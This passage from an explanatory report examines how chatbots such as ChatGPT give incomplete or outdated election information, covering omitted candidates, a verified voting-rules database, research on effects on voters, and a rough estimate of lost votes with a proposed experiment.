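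Open web search is particularly weak at listing candidates. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and left out at least one declared candidate in 89% of its answers. Much of the problem came from Arizona, where at least nine people were running and candidates were still filing. Incomplete lists are also unfair to the candidates they omit. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates.

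Velez would prefer chatbots to draw on a curated and verified database, though he also pointed out that few voters would otherwise spend hours on research. OpenAI now does this for voting rules. By 20 October 2026, ChatGPT was using information on registration, deadlines and polling places that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. The information covers the United States in several languages, and ChatGPT's answers link to official sources. Some states close registration about a month before an election, so the update may have come too late for some new voters.

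The institute's test took place four months earlier, so it cannot show how well the new system works. A database of this kind should mainly reduce errors from outdated facts. It would do little about rumours its compilers have not addressed, and nothing about users who ask for a fake notice. For voting rules, though, it looks better than blocking questions or giving only a list of links, as long as somebody keeps it current.

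### Whether wrong answers change votes or turnout

No published study appears to have measured whether chatbots' wrong answers have changed whether or how people voted. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that there has been little evidence on whether fears about misinformed voters are justified. Its own experiment measured people's knowledge of political issues, not their votes.

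The closest evidence comes from an experiment with an accurate chatbot, described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. It involved 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a non-partisan election encyclopedia, and the others used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide reported a greater intention to vote and chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely.

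This suggests that a chatbot can influence voters, but people who say they will vote don't always do it. A bad chatbot also might not do as much harm as this one did good. A person who reads a false claim about a candidate may doubt it or forget it. A wrong deadline does more direct harm, because a late ballot doesn't count.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect of wrong voting information could be. If 12% of adults ask a chatbot how to vote, 12% of them get a wrong or outdated answer, and a quarter of those lose their vote as a result, the loss is

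0.12 × 0.12 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0036

or about 4 adults in 1,000. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The poll included people who only planned to ask, the error rate comes from states chosen for their difficult rules, and many voters will check the answer or vote in time anyway. Such a loss could still matter in a very close race if it fell more heavily on one side's supporters. It probably would not fall evenly, since young voters and voters of colour are more likely to ask chatbots and Spanish answers contain more errors.

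An effect of this size would be very hard to detect in the general population, because a randomised experiment would need around 300,000 people in each group to reliably find a difference of 0.36 percentage points in turnout. Among people who do ask chatbots how to vote, the same assumptions imply a difference of 3 points, which would take about 4,400 people per group. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of these chatbot users a guide based on a verified database, let the other half use their usual chatbot, and check public records to see who voted. They would not have to deliberately give anyone false information.
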